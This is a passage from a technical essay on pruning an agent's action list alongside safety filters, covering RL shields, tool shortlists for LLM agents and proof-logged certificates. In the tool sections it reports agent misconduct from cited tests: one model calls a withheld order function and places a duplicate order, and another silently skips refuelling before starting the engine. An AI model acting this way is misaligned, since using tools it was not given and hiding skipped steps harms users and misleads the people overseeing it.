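Adding a speed filter can break the condition that safe actions pass through unchanged. Suppose the combined filter replaces the safe action *ramp* with *corridor* at s0. All its outputs are still safe and learning still converges, but to a value of 1 instead of 6.

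The condition is stronger than necessary, though. It is enough that all outputs are safe and that one optimal safe action passes unchanged in every viable state. A filtered backup then leaves the correct safe values unchanged, because the best safe action is among the outputs and no output can be worth more. Only one set of values has this property, so learning converges to the safe optimum. The joint test keeps such an action in every viable state, so it is compatible with this version of the theorem.

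An engineer may instead shorten the list before the agent proposes an action. The robot can then propose only *corridor* at s0 and *push* at s1, and the safety filter turns *push* into *back out*. The safety filter meets all its conditions and no list is empty, but the robot collects 1 because it can never propose *ramp*.

A speed filter that keeps learning also violates the condition that the filter stay fixed. In a finite problem, this does little harm if the filter only removes actions and always keeps an optimal safe one, because the removals eventually stop. If the filter keeps adding and removing actions, the value estimates may never converge.

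*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a related guarantee for problems that limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. An optimal policy under its shield can be converted into a safe policy for the original problem, with a return close to the best that any safe policy can achieve. The shield adds a safety level to each state to track how much risk the agent may still take. A speed filter would have to compare actions at the same safety level, much as it has to account for the remaining budget when costs add up.

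### How small losses add up

Many speed filters keep a good action without guaranteeing the best one. Suppose that in every viable state the filters leave a safe action a with

Q_safe(s, a) ≥ V_safe(s) − e

Let π be a policy that always chooses such an action, and let M be the most it loses, from any viable state, compared with the safe optimum. The loss from a state s has two parts, the loss from the current choice and the discounted loss from the next state onwards:

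V_safe(s) − V_π(s) ≤ e + γM

This is true in every viable state, including the one with the largest loss, so M ≤ e + γM, and therefore

M ≤ e / (1 − γ)

With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, and the loss can be that large. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and chooses between rewards of 1 and 0.9. Always taking 1 is worth 100, and always taking 0.9 is worth 90. Taking 0.9 once loses only 0.1, so a filter that tolerates a gap of 0.1 may delete the better action. To keep the total loss below 1 at this discount factor, e has to be below 0.01. In a task with H steps and no discounting, the bound is H × e.

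Si and Wei show that the total loss exactly equals the average loss per choice over the states the policy visits, with earlier visits weighted more, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 0.1 in only 1% of these weighted visits has a total loss of 0.1, compared with 10 if it lost 0.1 on every visit. Their problem has no safety rule, but the same algebra works if every list contains only safe actions.

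The loss from filtering is separate from the loss from choosing badly among the remaining actions. If a state has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and the filter keeps both, the filtering loss is zero, but the agent can still choose the action with reward 0 every time. If each estimate is within d of Q_safe, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to another 2d per choice. The bound becomes (e + 2d) / (1 − γ), which is 20 when e is 0.1, d is 0.05 and γ is 0.99. Exact backups over the remaining safe actions avoid the extra loss because they find the best policy using only those actions, which is at least as good as π.

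The bound also allows a looser version of the joint test. Let L(s) be a lower bound on the value of a known safe policy. The filter always keeps that policy's action b, and may delete any other action whose upper bound is at most L(s) + e. If it deletes the best safe action, b is worse by at most e, because the deleted action's value is at most L(s) + e and b's is at least L(s). This version can prune in states where the strict test removes nothing, and the engineer knows in advance how much return it could lose.

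### Pruning inside a tree search

Some planners make new value estimates at every decision by simulating possible futures. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a shield to POMCP, one such planner for agents that cannot observe their state directly. POMCP keeps a sample of states the agent might be in, simulates many sequences of actions from them, and stores the average return of each branch in a tree. The agent then takes the action with the best average.

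The simplest approach is to remove unsafe actions from the current decision before the simulations start. The agent's real actions are then safe, but the simulations can still include unsafe actions at later steps. At s0 the shield allows both *corridor* and *ramp*. Simulations that enter the corridor can use *push*, so the estimate for *corridor* rises towards 10 and the robot goes in. At s1 the shield removes *push*, so the robot backs out and receives 1.

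Sheng and colleagues' alternative checks every simulated action and prunes its branch if the action could lead outside the region where safety is guaranteed. *Corridor* is then worth 1 and *ramp* is worth 6. They compared both approaches on grid-world tasks in which reaching the goal earns 1,000. The table gives average returns over ten runs, with a shield that the program computes separately for each part of the map.

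| Task | No shield | Shield only at the current decision | Shield inside simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 grid | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Refuelling, 12 × 12 grid | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Rock sampling, 8 × 8 grid | 1,013.3 | 406.6 | 1,091.5 |
| Rock sampling, 9 × 9 grid | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

The planner without a shield entered unsafe states in all four tasks, while the shielded planners never did. Shielding the simulations gave a higher return in all 15 comparisons that Sheng and colleagues report, including those with a single shield for the whole map. Planning time per step stayed close to that of the unshielded planner.

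A simulation may reveal that an action is unsafe only after several harmless tries. In one example, a robot overshoots its target 20% of the time and hits an obstacle only when it does. When the planner prunes such a branch, it should remove the branch's earlier returns from the averages above it. A speed filter inside the tree should wait for this correction before it compares branches, or it may delete *ramp* because of returns from *push*.

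Looking ahead can also help an agent that learned its values without a shield. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* uses a model to simulate the agent's next N steps and intervenes if they include an unsafe action. With N = 2, it would detect at s0 that the robot was heading for *push* and could send it up the ramp while that was still possible, whereas with N = 1 it would intervene only at s1.

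## When the speed filter is learned or heuristic

The loss bounds for a pruned list need a number e that limits the loss from filtering in every viable state. Engineers train most speed filters in use on examples or write them as rules of thumb, and most come with no such number. Unlike the exact elimination tests, these filters can delete an action without evidence that a safe replacement exists.

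### Learning which commands to skip

Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, trained an agent to play the text game Zork, in which the player can type more than a thousand possible commands at any moment. The game rejects commands that make no sense, for example by replying that there are no trees to climb. One neural network learned the value of each command from the game's score, while another learned to predict rejections. The agent chose only among commands that the game seemed likely to accept, and used the same shortened list in its value backups. Because rejections are immediate but points may arrive many moves later, the agent can learn which commands to skip long before it learns which ones to choose.

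The filter removes a command if its predicted rejection rate, minus a margin for uncertainty, is above a threshold. Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this never removes a valid command, provided the expected rejection rate is a linear function of the features that describe the state. In the experiments, a network learned those features and the margin setting stayed fixed, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. On a quest with 215 commands, the agent did about as well as one given only the 35 relevant commands. In the full game, it scored 16 with 1,227 commands, while the same method scored 39 when given 131 commands from a tutorial.

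This method does not consider safety. Its proof assumes that every command an optimal policy uses is valid, so it guarantees that all optimal policies are kept only for the game without a safety requirement. If the game rejects only impossible commands, removing them does little harm, because they do nothing. The exception is a state in which the safe choice is to do nothing and the agent has no other way to wait.

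Generalisation is a greater risk. Suppose a building robot can send a command to open the fire doors, but the control system rejects it unless an alarm is on. Training produces thousands of rejections and perhaps two acceptances. If the features barely reflect the alarm, the predicted rejection rate stays near 1 even during a fire, and the filter deletes the command. The robot then stops trying it, so it collects no data that could correct the error.

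Zahavy and colleagues also want the filter to remove actions that merely fail often, such as a sentence that 90% of listeners don't understand. Such a filter would also remove a distress call that fails nine times in ten, even when nothing else could help.

### Steering limits and lists of moves

Dynamic masking, one of the driving filters that Delavari and colleagues tested, is a fixed rule that allows only steering settings within two steps of the current one, where a step is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. It is meant to rule out changes that the car can't physically make and to produce smoother driving. The allowed settings don't depend on danger or reward, so going from straight ahead to full lock takes five decisions even if an obstacle has just appeared. If the car can't steer faster than that anyway, the mask removes no usable options, but a mask tighter than the physical limit delays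 an evasive turn.

The action list has two throttle settings, 0 and 0.2, and no brake, so a safety filter for this car would have to supply its own braking command.

A language model chooses an action by writing it, so an engineer can state the mask in the prompt. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to choose chess moves from a list in the prompt, with a penalty for any answer outside the list. During training, the model answers the same position several times. If none of the answers is the move that a chess engine scores highest, the software removes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again. This repeats until the model chooses the highest-scoring move or reaches the limit on rounds.

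This filter deletes moves only during training, to make the model try different ones. It doesn't account for safety either. If an engineer used the same procedure for the delivery robot at s1 and scored actions by reward alone, the target would be *push*. Once the model had tried *back out*, the software would delete that action and penalise the model for choosing it again.

Listing the allowed functions in the prompt doesn't stop a model from calling others. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tests that withhold a function the user's request needs. In one test, the user asked to buy shares, and the model xLAM-2-8b called the missing order function anyway, with correct arguments. It did the same in 92.3% of 78 audited failures. When the test restored the order function a turn later, the model placed a duplicate order. A safety mask therefore has to block forbidden calls in software,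 whatever the prompt lists.

### Shortlists of tools

An agent built on a language model often acts by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email. Tool descriptions take up space in the prompt, and too many of them slow the model down. GitHub describes this problem for its coding assistant Copilot, which can have access to hundreds of tools. GitHub's solution combines 13 core tools with groups of related tools. The software turns the user's request and each group into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and selects the groups whose embeddings are closest to that of the request.

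According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, this method reached 94.5% "tool use coverage" in GitHub's benchmarks, compared with 87.5% when a language model selected the tools and 69.0% with a fixed list. If coverage is the chance that a needed tool is on the shortlist, and misses are independent, the shortlist will contain all the tools for a five-tool task only about 75% of the time. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) and *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) address this problem of finding the complete set.

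Leaving out a tool the agent needs does less harm if the agent can still retrieve it. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a design in which the model is always given the name and description of each deferred tool, and loads the details when it searches for that tool. The agent can still take actions that need a deferred tool, but the search makes them slower.

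Ranking tools by similarity to the request ignores safety, so precautions may rank low. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old customer records. Tools for finding and deleting records resemble the request, but a backup tool doesn't. If the shortlist omits the backup tool and a safety filter forbids deletion without a backup, the agent can't do a task it could have done safely with the full list.

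The agent might then tell the user that its tools can't do the job. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should decline to act, counts this response as correct when the available tools are inadequate. Here, though, the system has adequate tools that the shortlist left out, so the software should search the full list before the agent gives up.

An agent may also carry on without the missing tool. In another case from *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, the user wanted to refuel a car and start the engine, but the refuelling function was unavailable. The model Qwen3-8B skipped the refuelling without comment and started the engine. An agent with no safety filter that behaved this way with the customer records would delete them without a backup.

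### Whether asking and stopping survive

A shortlist can easily lose options such as asking, waiting, refusing and stopping, because users rarely request them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested one such option by running coding agents with and without a tool for escalating a problem to a human. Without it, some models often used all 80 allowed steps, and others continued for dozens of calls after they had enough evidence to stop. When given the tool, these models used it readily, and the share of their runs that ended at the step limit fell by 37 to 73 percentage points.

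The tool also led ten runs to escalate temporary faults without attempting a repair, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls. One model's repair rate on these faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

This experiment tests whether having the option helps, not whether a shortlist would keep it. There seems to be no established measurement of how often shortlists keep such options. Overall coverage is a poor substitute because rarely needed options hardly affect it. If one tool request in 200 is for escalation, a shortlist that always drops the escalation tool can still reach 99.5% coverage.

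### An optimal action lost in 195 of 200 runs

A filter can lose the best action even when it has plenty of data. Song and Marrero tested a statistical filter on small simulated problems with two actions. For each decision, the filter simulates every action many times and keeps those whose average result isn't significantly worse than a reference action's. Each result is the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows (the continuation value). The tests used 300 batches of 512 simulated outcomes and a loss limit of 0.03. The table shows results from 200 runs of each problem at the 5% significance level.

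| Problem | Runs that excluded an optimal action | Runs over the loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good actions | 12 | 0 |
| Ten decisions with small differences | 0 | 2 |
| Two stages, estimated continuation values | 195 | 0 |
| Two stages, exact continuation values | 33 | 0 |

With estimated continuation values, the filter excluded an optimal action in 195 of 200 runs, but the loss never exceeded the limit. An error in a continuation value affects all 300 batches equally, so averaging over them can't remove it. Adding batches only narrows the filter's confidence bounds around a slightly wrong estimate of how the actions compare. The bounds were correct for the true action values in only five runs.

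Small samples cause a simpler error. Song and Marrero calculate an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.501 and the other does so with probability 0.5. After 11 trials of each, the worse action has the higher total reward 41% of the time.

On the problem with ten decisions, the filter failed in the opposite way. It kept every optimal action but also slightly worse ones, and in two runs the worst sequence of permitted choices exceeded the loss limit. This happened far more often in treatment plans for 244 patients. With forecasts treated as exact, the filter excluded an optimal treatment for only 14 patients, but 203 plans allowed a sequence of choices that exceeded the limit.

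None of these tests includes a separate hazard. In the 195 runs, losing an optimal action did little harm because the remaining choices earned almost as much. If the remaining choices had been unsafe, the loss figures would have been just as low.

### Why a low average loss doesn't protect a rare safe option

An average loss gives little weight to states the agent seldom visits. Suppose a warehouse robot has to stop for a person in one decision out of 10,000, and a speed filter always deletes *stop* then. If we count each deletion as a loss of 5, the average loss is only 0.0005 per decision. But a fleet of 100 robots, each making 1,000 decisions a day, would need the missing action ten times a day. If the reward ignores collisions, the measured loss is zero, because stopping only delays the robot.

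Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, prove a guarantee about average loss. They study mid-training, a stage in which a language model imitates expert examples before reinforcement learning begins. In their analysis, the examples prune the model's options to a small set that works across many tasks. A set is ε-optimal for a task if the best policy that uses only this set loses at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough examples, the average loss from pruning is, with high probability, at most

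ε(1 − σ) + σ / (1 − γ)

Here σ limits the share of tasks on which the loss may exceed ε. On those tasks, the loss can be as high as 1 / (1 − γ), the largest return possible. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.001, the average loss is at most about 0.2, but the loss can reach 100 on almost one task in a thousand.

The proof relies on examples to expose bad sets. If a set fails on a share σ of tasks, the chance that N independent examples all miss those tasks is (1 − σ)^N. Suppose one task in 10,000 requires the agent to ask for permission. A sample of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of including no such task, and a 95% chance of including one requires about 30,000 examples. Even if the examples include such a task, the experts in the theorem maximise return, so they ask for permission only if the reward makes it worthwhile.

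Later reinforcement learning on the pruned set can't recover this loss. In practice, a language model rarely gives an action exactly zero probability, so mid-training prunes less sharply than the theorem assumes.

### Null-move pruning in chess

Chess programs have long used a heuristic that can make them miss the only good move. In null-move pruning, the program lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If the side that passed still does so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program skips it without trying any real moves. This usually works because making a move is nearly always better than passing.

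It fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off passing than making any legal move. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e6, and Black has only a king on e8. White wins by pushing the pawn to e7. Black's only legal move is then king to f7, after which White plays king to d7 and promotes the pawn. If Black could pass instead, White would have to abandon the pawn or give stalemate, drawing the game.

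A program that tests the pass therefore scores the position after the pawn move as a draw. If it has already found another way to draw, it discards White's only winning move. In other positions, the same error can make it discard the only move that avoids defeat. As with *push* in the robot example, the program rejects a real option because of an action that nobody is allowed to take.

Chess engines guard against this by turning the heuristic off where it is likely to fail, typically when the side to move is in check or has only a king and pawns, the material with which zugzwang is most common. Some engines also verify the result by searching the position again at reduced depth without the pass. Some errors remain, because zugzwang can occur with more pieces on the board and a shallow search can miss it. Similarly, an engineer can switch off a learned filter in states that resemble known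 failures and use a slower method to check some of the actions it removes.

### Actions the filter may never remove

An engineer who can't prove that a filter keeps the safe options can exempt some actions from it. Copilot offers a version of this. According to GitHub's documentation, users can configure a tool server so that Copilot never defers that server's tools. By default, Copilot also loads every tool that a custom agent lists by name.

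A protected list guarantees a safe action only if it contains one in every viable state. With a certified backup controller, the engineer can protect the action it would take in the current state. A classical shield also keeps this action, so the agent always has a safe way to continue, however poor the learned filter is. A fixed list such as "stop, wait, ask" guarantees less, because stopping isn't safe on a level crossing and asking doesn't help if the answer comes too late.

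Protecting safe actions from the filter doesn't guarantee good performance, because the filter can still delete a better action such as *ramp*. Without a shield to remove unsafe actions, the agent may also choose an unsafe action over a protected one.

### Measuring how often safe actions survive

The engineer can also measure the filter's failure rate by sampling states from normal operation, finding the safe actions in each with a slow but trusted method, and counting the states in which the filter removes every safe action. If there are no failures in n independent states, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.1% for 3,000 states. If there are some failures, the engineer can use a Clopper–Pearson interval, as Song and Marrero did for their coverage rates.

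Even a failure rate of 0.1% per decision can be too high. If failures are independent, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions has a 63% chance of at least one.

The overall failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in states with few safe actions. Suppose a filter deletes each safe action independently with probability 5%. It almost never deletes all the safe actions in a state that has ten, but it does so 5% of the time in a state that has only one. If 1% of states have one safe action and the rest have ten, the overall failure rate is only 0.05%. The engineer should therefore report a separate rate for states with few safe actions, and collect more of these states if the sample contains too few.

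The bound applies only to the kinds of states in the sample. Si and Wei point out that filtering changes which states the agent visits, so a threshold chosen under one policy may not work under another. Their recommender therefore keeps adjusting its threshold during use. A miss occurs when no action from a target set passes the threshold. For a target miss rate α and a step size η, each miss loosens the threshold by η(1 − α), and each hit tightens it by ηα. After T decisions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

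(W + η) / (ηT)

where W is the range covered by the starting threshold and the target actions' best scores. With W = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the difference is at most 0.0021, even if the policy changes along the way.

This bound limits the miss rate from below as well as above. If the filter never misses, the threshold tightens until it does, so the method eventually produces misses at about the target rate. Si and Wei use a target set of actions that appear close to optimal, and occasionally missing those is acceptable in a recommender. If the target set were the safe actions and α were 0.05, the filter would reject every safe action in about one decision in 20. The bound also doesn't limit misses in any particular state. The method needs feedback on whether a safe action passed, which may be hard to get during operation.

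### Pruning after the safety filter

Under a hard safety rule, the agent can stay safe without any proof about the speed filter if a classical shield, computed on the full list of actions, runs first. The shield's guarantee still holds as long as the speed filter then keeps at least one allowed action in each state, even if it ranks actions at random.

If no action passes the speed filter's threshold, the filter can fall back on the action with the best score. This fallback can't restore *push* once the shield has run.

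The agent may still perform badly, since nothing limits how much return it loses when the speed filter drops actions. This order also saves less time, because the shield has to check every action before the speed filter can drop any. If the shield simulates each action, the check may take longer than the agent takes to choose one.

The argument fails for a safety filter that looks only one step ahead, because an action can pass its check and still lead to a dead end. It also fails for a cost budget. In the example with two rooms, a safety filter that allows every action used by some safe policy permits *fast* in each room. If the speed filter then keeps only the action with the highest reward, the robot works fast in both rooms and exceeds its budget. To prevent this, the engineer has to protect a complete policy that meets the budget and check that the agent can't exceed the budget by combining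 that policy's actions with others.

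## Checking removals with machine-readable proofs

A program can misapply a pruning rule even when a proof on paper shows that the rule keeps the safe options. Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation*, describe a case from the 2013 competition for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a formula. The winner of one track succeeded partly because of a bug in its symmetry-breaking tool, which meant the solver could declare a formula unsatisfiable before it had started to solve it.

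The competition's main track now requires proof logging. The solver writes a log with a justification for each step, and a separate, much simpler program checks every step against the original problem. Users then only have to trust the checker, because if a solver bug leads to a wrong answer, at least one step in the log will fail the check.

Bogaerts and colleagues built their method into a checker called VeriPB, which reads problems as linear inequalities over 0-1 variables. Many steps in its logs are deductions, such as adding two inequalities, and these never remove a feasible solution. Removing a solution because a better one exists requires a different kind of step.

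### What the dominance rule checks

VeriPB keeps constraints in two lists. The core list starts with the problem's own constraints, which should include the safety requirement. The derived list contains constraints the solver has added. Before its first removal of this kind, the solver declares an order on assignments and proves it is transitive.

To remove some assignments, the solver writes down a new constraint C that they violate, and a witness, which is a recipe for changing them (for example, "swap x₁ and x₂"). The checker then takes any assignment that satisfies both lists but violates C, and verifies that the changed assignment

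- satisfies every core constraint,
- costs no more, and
- comes strictly earlier in the declared order.

Bogaerts and colleagues call this rule dominance-based strengthening. A few deductions from the inequalities cover all the assignments, so the checker doesn't go through them one at a time.

The first two checks correspond to Chu and Stuckey's constraint and objective conditions, and the third prevents replacement loops. A replacement with a lower cost still fails if it comes later in the order, so the solver should declare an order that agrees with the cost. Bogaerts and colleagues also describe a variant that uses the order only to break ties.

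The solver may also remove any assignment that is no better than the best solution it has found so far. The checker accepts that solution only if it satisfies every core constraint. Similarly, the joint test takes its lower bound only from a policy known to be safe.

### Two routes, one of them closed

Suppose a robot can use a corridor, which takes 2 minutes, or a ramp, which takes 5. Let p be 1 if it uses the corridor and q be 1 if it uses the ramp, and let each be 0 otherwise. It needs at least one route, so p + q ≥ 1, and the time to minimize is 2p + 5q minutes. The declared order ranks assignments by p + 2q, lowest first.

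To remove "ramp without corridor", the solver would add the constraint p ≥ q, with a witness that swaps p and q. Only p = 0, q = 1 violates this constraint, and the swap turns it into p = 1, q = 0. The table shows the checks with both routes open, and with a safety constraint p = 0 that closes the corridor.

| Check after the swap | Both routes open | Corridor closed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one route | 1 ≥ 1, passes | 1 ≥ 1, passes |
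| Corridor not used | not required | p = 1, fails |
| Cost no higher | 2 ≤ 5, passes | 2 ≤ 5, passes |
| Strictly earlier in the order | 1 < 2, passes | 1 < 2, passes |
| Result | removal accepted | removal rejected |

With the corridor closed, no other witness would work either, because the ramp alone is the only assignment left.

An engineer can later add a safety constraint to the problem file and recheck the old log. VeriPB's logs refer to constraints by number, so those references would need updating first. If the checker rejects a removal, the removal's witness no longer works. The removal may still be harmless, but it needs a new proof.

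### Why core constraints have to stay

The changed assignment doesn't have to satisfy the derived constraints, so an earlier rule may already have removed it. This is safe because every removal uses the same order, so the chain of replacements can't loop and ends at an assignment that all the rules keep. The solver can therefore add rules one at a time without revisiting the old ones.

This argument depends on the core constraints, because every replacement has to satisfy them. Bogaerts and colleagues show that a solver that can delete them freely can "prove" that a solvable problem has no solution. Suppose p = 1 means that a brake is on, the only core constraint is p = 1, and the declared order puts p = 0 first. The solver copies the constraint to the derived list and then deletes the original. Because the core list is now empty, the solver can use p = 0 as the replacement and remove p =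 1. The log then contains both p = 1 and p = 0 as constraints, which contradict each other.

In its strict mode, VeriPB lets a solver delete a core constraint only with a proof that the remaining core constraints would justify adding it back. A looser mode skips this proof but empties the derived list at each such deletion. The looser mode is sound for proving that a problem has no solution, but it can admit solutions that the original problem forbids. A log that certifies which actions are safe should therefore use the strict mode.

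### What the experiments covered

Bogaerts and colleagues tested symmetry breaking on 1,089 formulas from SAT competitions, and the proof checker VeriPB verified the added constraints for 1,058 of them. The solver could solve 84 of the formulas only with symmetry breaking, and VeriPB confirmed 81 of those results.

They also used the rule on a puzzle where the solver places the numbers 1 to 8 in eight circles so that no adjacent circles hold consecutive numbers. The checker confirmed that three constraints, each of which removes mirror-image solutions, are valid together. A person can easily think of these constraints, but it is harder to see whether all three can be used at once.

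In another test, a solver discovered removals while searching for the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The solver skips a point if it has already tried another point with at least the same links. Computing these relations in advance would take too long, so the solver finds them during the search, when the derived list is already full of constraints from abandoned branches. The dominance rule still works because it has to preserve only the core list, whereas a rule that had to preserve the derived constraints would fail. A planner that prunes inside its search tree could log its removals in the same way.

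Hoen and colleagues applied proof logging to presolve for integer programs with 0-1 variables. Feasibility-based reductions can be proved by deduction alone, but objective-based reductions need a witness. For example, if one variable in a minimization problem adds no more to the objective than another and helps at least as much with every constraint, the witness swaps the two.

An engineer who expects constraints to be added later can use the proof log to find the removals that will remain valid, by excluding every step that depends on a witness or on the cost of a known solution.

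### The cost of logging and checking

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) gives more recent figures, for a solver that repeatedly looks for the set with the lowest total weight that contains at least one element from each of several groups. It also reports that proof logging exposed wrong claims of optimality, nine by Gurobi and four by an exact version of SCIP.

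| Work | Extra time for logging | Time for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bogaerts and colleagues, symmetry breaking | at most 32% for 99% of formulas | at most 3.2 times the symmetry-breaking time for 75% of formulas, and 20 times for 95% |
| Hoen and colleagues, presolve | at most 6% on average | about 15 to 22 times the presolve time on average |
| Hitting-set solver | median 10.7% | median 5.9 times the solving time |

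Logging can add more overhead than this. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) reports 27% to 54% on similar test problems for the presolver that Hoen and colleagues used. The overhead also depends on the log format. On one problem with 135,206 variable fixings, presolve took 3.3 seconds when Hoen and colleagues logged only the changes to the objective. Writing out the whole objective each time took 6,625 seconds and produced a 138-gigabyte log.

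Checking takes the larger share of the time, and some problems take much longer than average. For a quarter of Hoen and colleagues' problems, checking took at least 193 times as long as presolve. An engineer can usually accept this delay for a fixed action list checked once before deployment, but probably not for a list that changes at every decision.

The original method handled large symmetries poorly because it compares assignments by treating them as binary numbers. With 1,000 variables, the first gets a weight of 2^999, which has 301 digits. In *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025), Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues replaced these weights with extra variables that record whether two assignments agree up to a given position. In their experiments, logging then slowed symmetry breaking by only a constant factor, and checking was much faster than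 before. They added the new method to VeriPB and its backend CakePB, a checker whose code has a formal proof of correctness.

### Exact arithmetic

Most integer programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they accept small constraint violations. For example, a solver with a tolerance of one millionth may accept a replacement with a speed of 30.0000005 when the limit is 30, but an exact checker would reject it.

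*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced an exact mode for linear problems with rational data. The mode uses no tolerances and writes a certificate for its bounds on the optimal value in the VIPR format. In 2024, Hoen and colleagues noted that VIPR could verify only feasibility-based reasoning, so a certificate was valid only if the presolve steps were correct. An overlooked safety constraint causes harm in objective-based presolve, so anyone relying on a VIPR certificate needs to know whether it covers those steps.

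VeriPB avoids rounding by using whole-number coefficients, but the engineer still has to convert physical limits into whole numbers and should round them in the safe direction. For example, a minimum distance of 12.4 metres should be rounded up to 13 metres.

### Proofs for optimal plans

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, certify that no plan costs less than a bound B. The certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. The checker verifies three statements:

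1. The set contains the starting state with cost 0.
2. If the set contains a pair, it also contains every pair that one more action can produce at a total cost below B.
3. The set contains no goal state with a cost below B.

Together, these statements rule out a plan cheaper than B. If a real plan costs exactly B, it is optimal.

The second statement covers every action in the written task, including those that a speed filter removed. An engineer can therefore write the task with its safety requirement and full action list, then ask for a certificate for the pruned planner's answer. If the filter deleted the start of a better safe plan, no valid certificate exists. Nobody could certify that a return of 1 is the best the delivery robot can safely achieve, because the ramp gives 6. The same kind of certificate can show that a task has no plan at all. Requiring one would have exposed the robot's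 false report that no safe policy existed.

Dold and colleagues show theoretically that logging slows the standard search algorithm A* by at most a constant factor, provided that it also slows the algorithm's cost estimates by at most a constant factor. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), Traytel gives a machine-checked proof that the certificates are sound. According to *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the published archive entry, AI models including Claude Fable 5 helped produce the formalisation.

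In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) prove properties of the planner instead of logging each run. A language model writes a function that estimates the remaining cost from any state, along with a proof that the function never overestimates. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. With these functions, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner without such proofs, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three new domains, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

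Each proof relies on assumptions about the task, which the planner checks before it starts. These checks uncovered an error in a competition task, which listed a tile as free although a robot was on it. The guarantee covers the plans LeanPlan finds, but not a conclusion that no plan exists.

LeanPlan also drops actions that can't affect the goal. Braking might be one of them, so an engineer would have to write the safety requirement into the goal or into the conditions for other actions.

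### What a valid proof can miss

A proof covers only the written model. If the engineer forgets to write down that the corridor is closed, the checker correctly accepts the removal of the ramp, and the robot is left with no route. *PBLean* (2026), which checks VeriPB proofs in Lean, warns that a certificate doesn't show whether the constraints describe the intended problem.

The check also does not cover pruning done before the log begins. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) acknowledges such a gap in its own proof of optimality, which covers a formula that already includes symmetry-breaking constraints but does not justify adding them. An engineer who shortens the action list before writing the model creates the same gap. *LeanCSP* (2026) shows one way to close it, by verifying symmetry-breaking constraints in Lean.

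Learned filters don't normally produce witnesses. A network may give an action a low score without identifying a replacement or showing that one is safe. An engineer could have the network propose a replacement too, and apply only the removals that pass the check. Proposals can come from any source, such as LeanPlan's language model, because a bad one only wastes time.

### A certificate for an agent's action list

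An agent that chooses its own actions needs a guarantee for the whole list, not just for one plan. Under a hard safety rule, a certificate could use the joint test. It would contain the model, the safety requirement, the removed actions, and three items for each viable state s: a safe action b(s), a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound W(s). With finitely many states and either a discount factor below 1 or a fixed horizon, the checker would verify that:

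- b(s) leads only to states on the list, which includes the starting state;
- L(s) ≤ r(s, b(s)) + γ Σⱼ P(j | s, b(s)) L(j);
- W(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ P(j | s, a) W(j) for every action a that the safety filter allows;
- for each removed action a that the safety filter allows, r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ P(j | s, a) W(j) < L(s).

The first two checks show that a safe policy achieves at least L, and the third shows that no safe policy achieves more than W. The last check is the joint test. With a fixed horizon, each bound also depends on the number of steps left.

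For the delivery robot, the safe actions are *ramp* at s0, *back out* at s1 and *drive* at s2. Both bounds are 6 at s0, 1 at s1, 6 at s2 and 0 at the end of the episode. The checker accepts the removal of *corridor*, because 1 < 6. It rejects the removal of *ramp*, because 6 is not less than 6, and of *back out*, because 1 is not less than 1. The original speed filter relied on a value of 10 at s0, which fails the second check because no safe action supports it.

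These checks take one pass through the model, but a model with billions of states would need general proofs like LeanPlan's. The transition probabilities must be exact, or the certificate must cover a range of them. Under a cost budget, each removal would also need a proof that its replacement doesn't raise the expected cost.

None of the systems described here produces the whole certificate. VeriPB's logs don't handle probabilities directly, and the two planning systems certify a finished plan, not a list an agent can keep choosing from. They come closest on deterministic tasks with a fixed horizon. An engineer could write such a task as a 0–1 program that includes the safety requirement, then log each removal with the dominance rule. A successful check would show that at least one optimal safe plan remains, if any safe plan exists.

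## Testing the combination and acting when no action is left

Tests take less effort than certificates. They can't prove that two filters are jointly sound, but they can quickly show that the filters aren't, even when there is a published proof of soundness. Neele, Valmari and Willemse (2021), in *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction*, found a flaw in an early correctness argument for stubborn sets and gave a counterexample. The flaw had little effect on existing programs because they all compute a correct approximation of the theory.

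### Solving small problems twice

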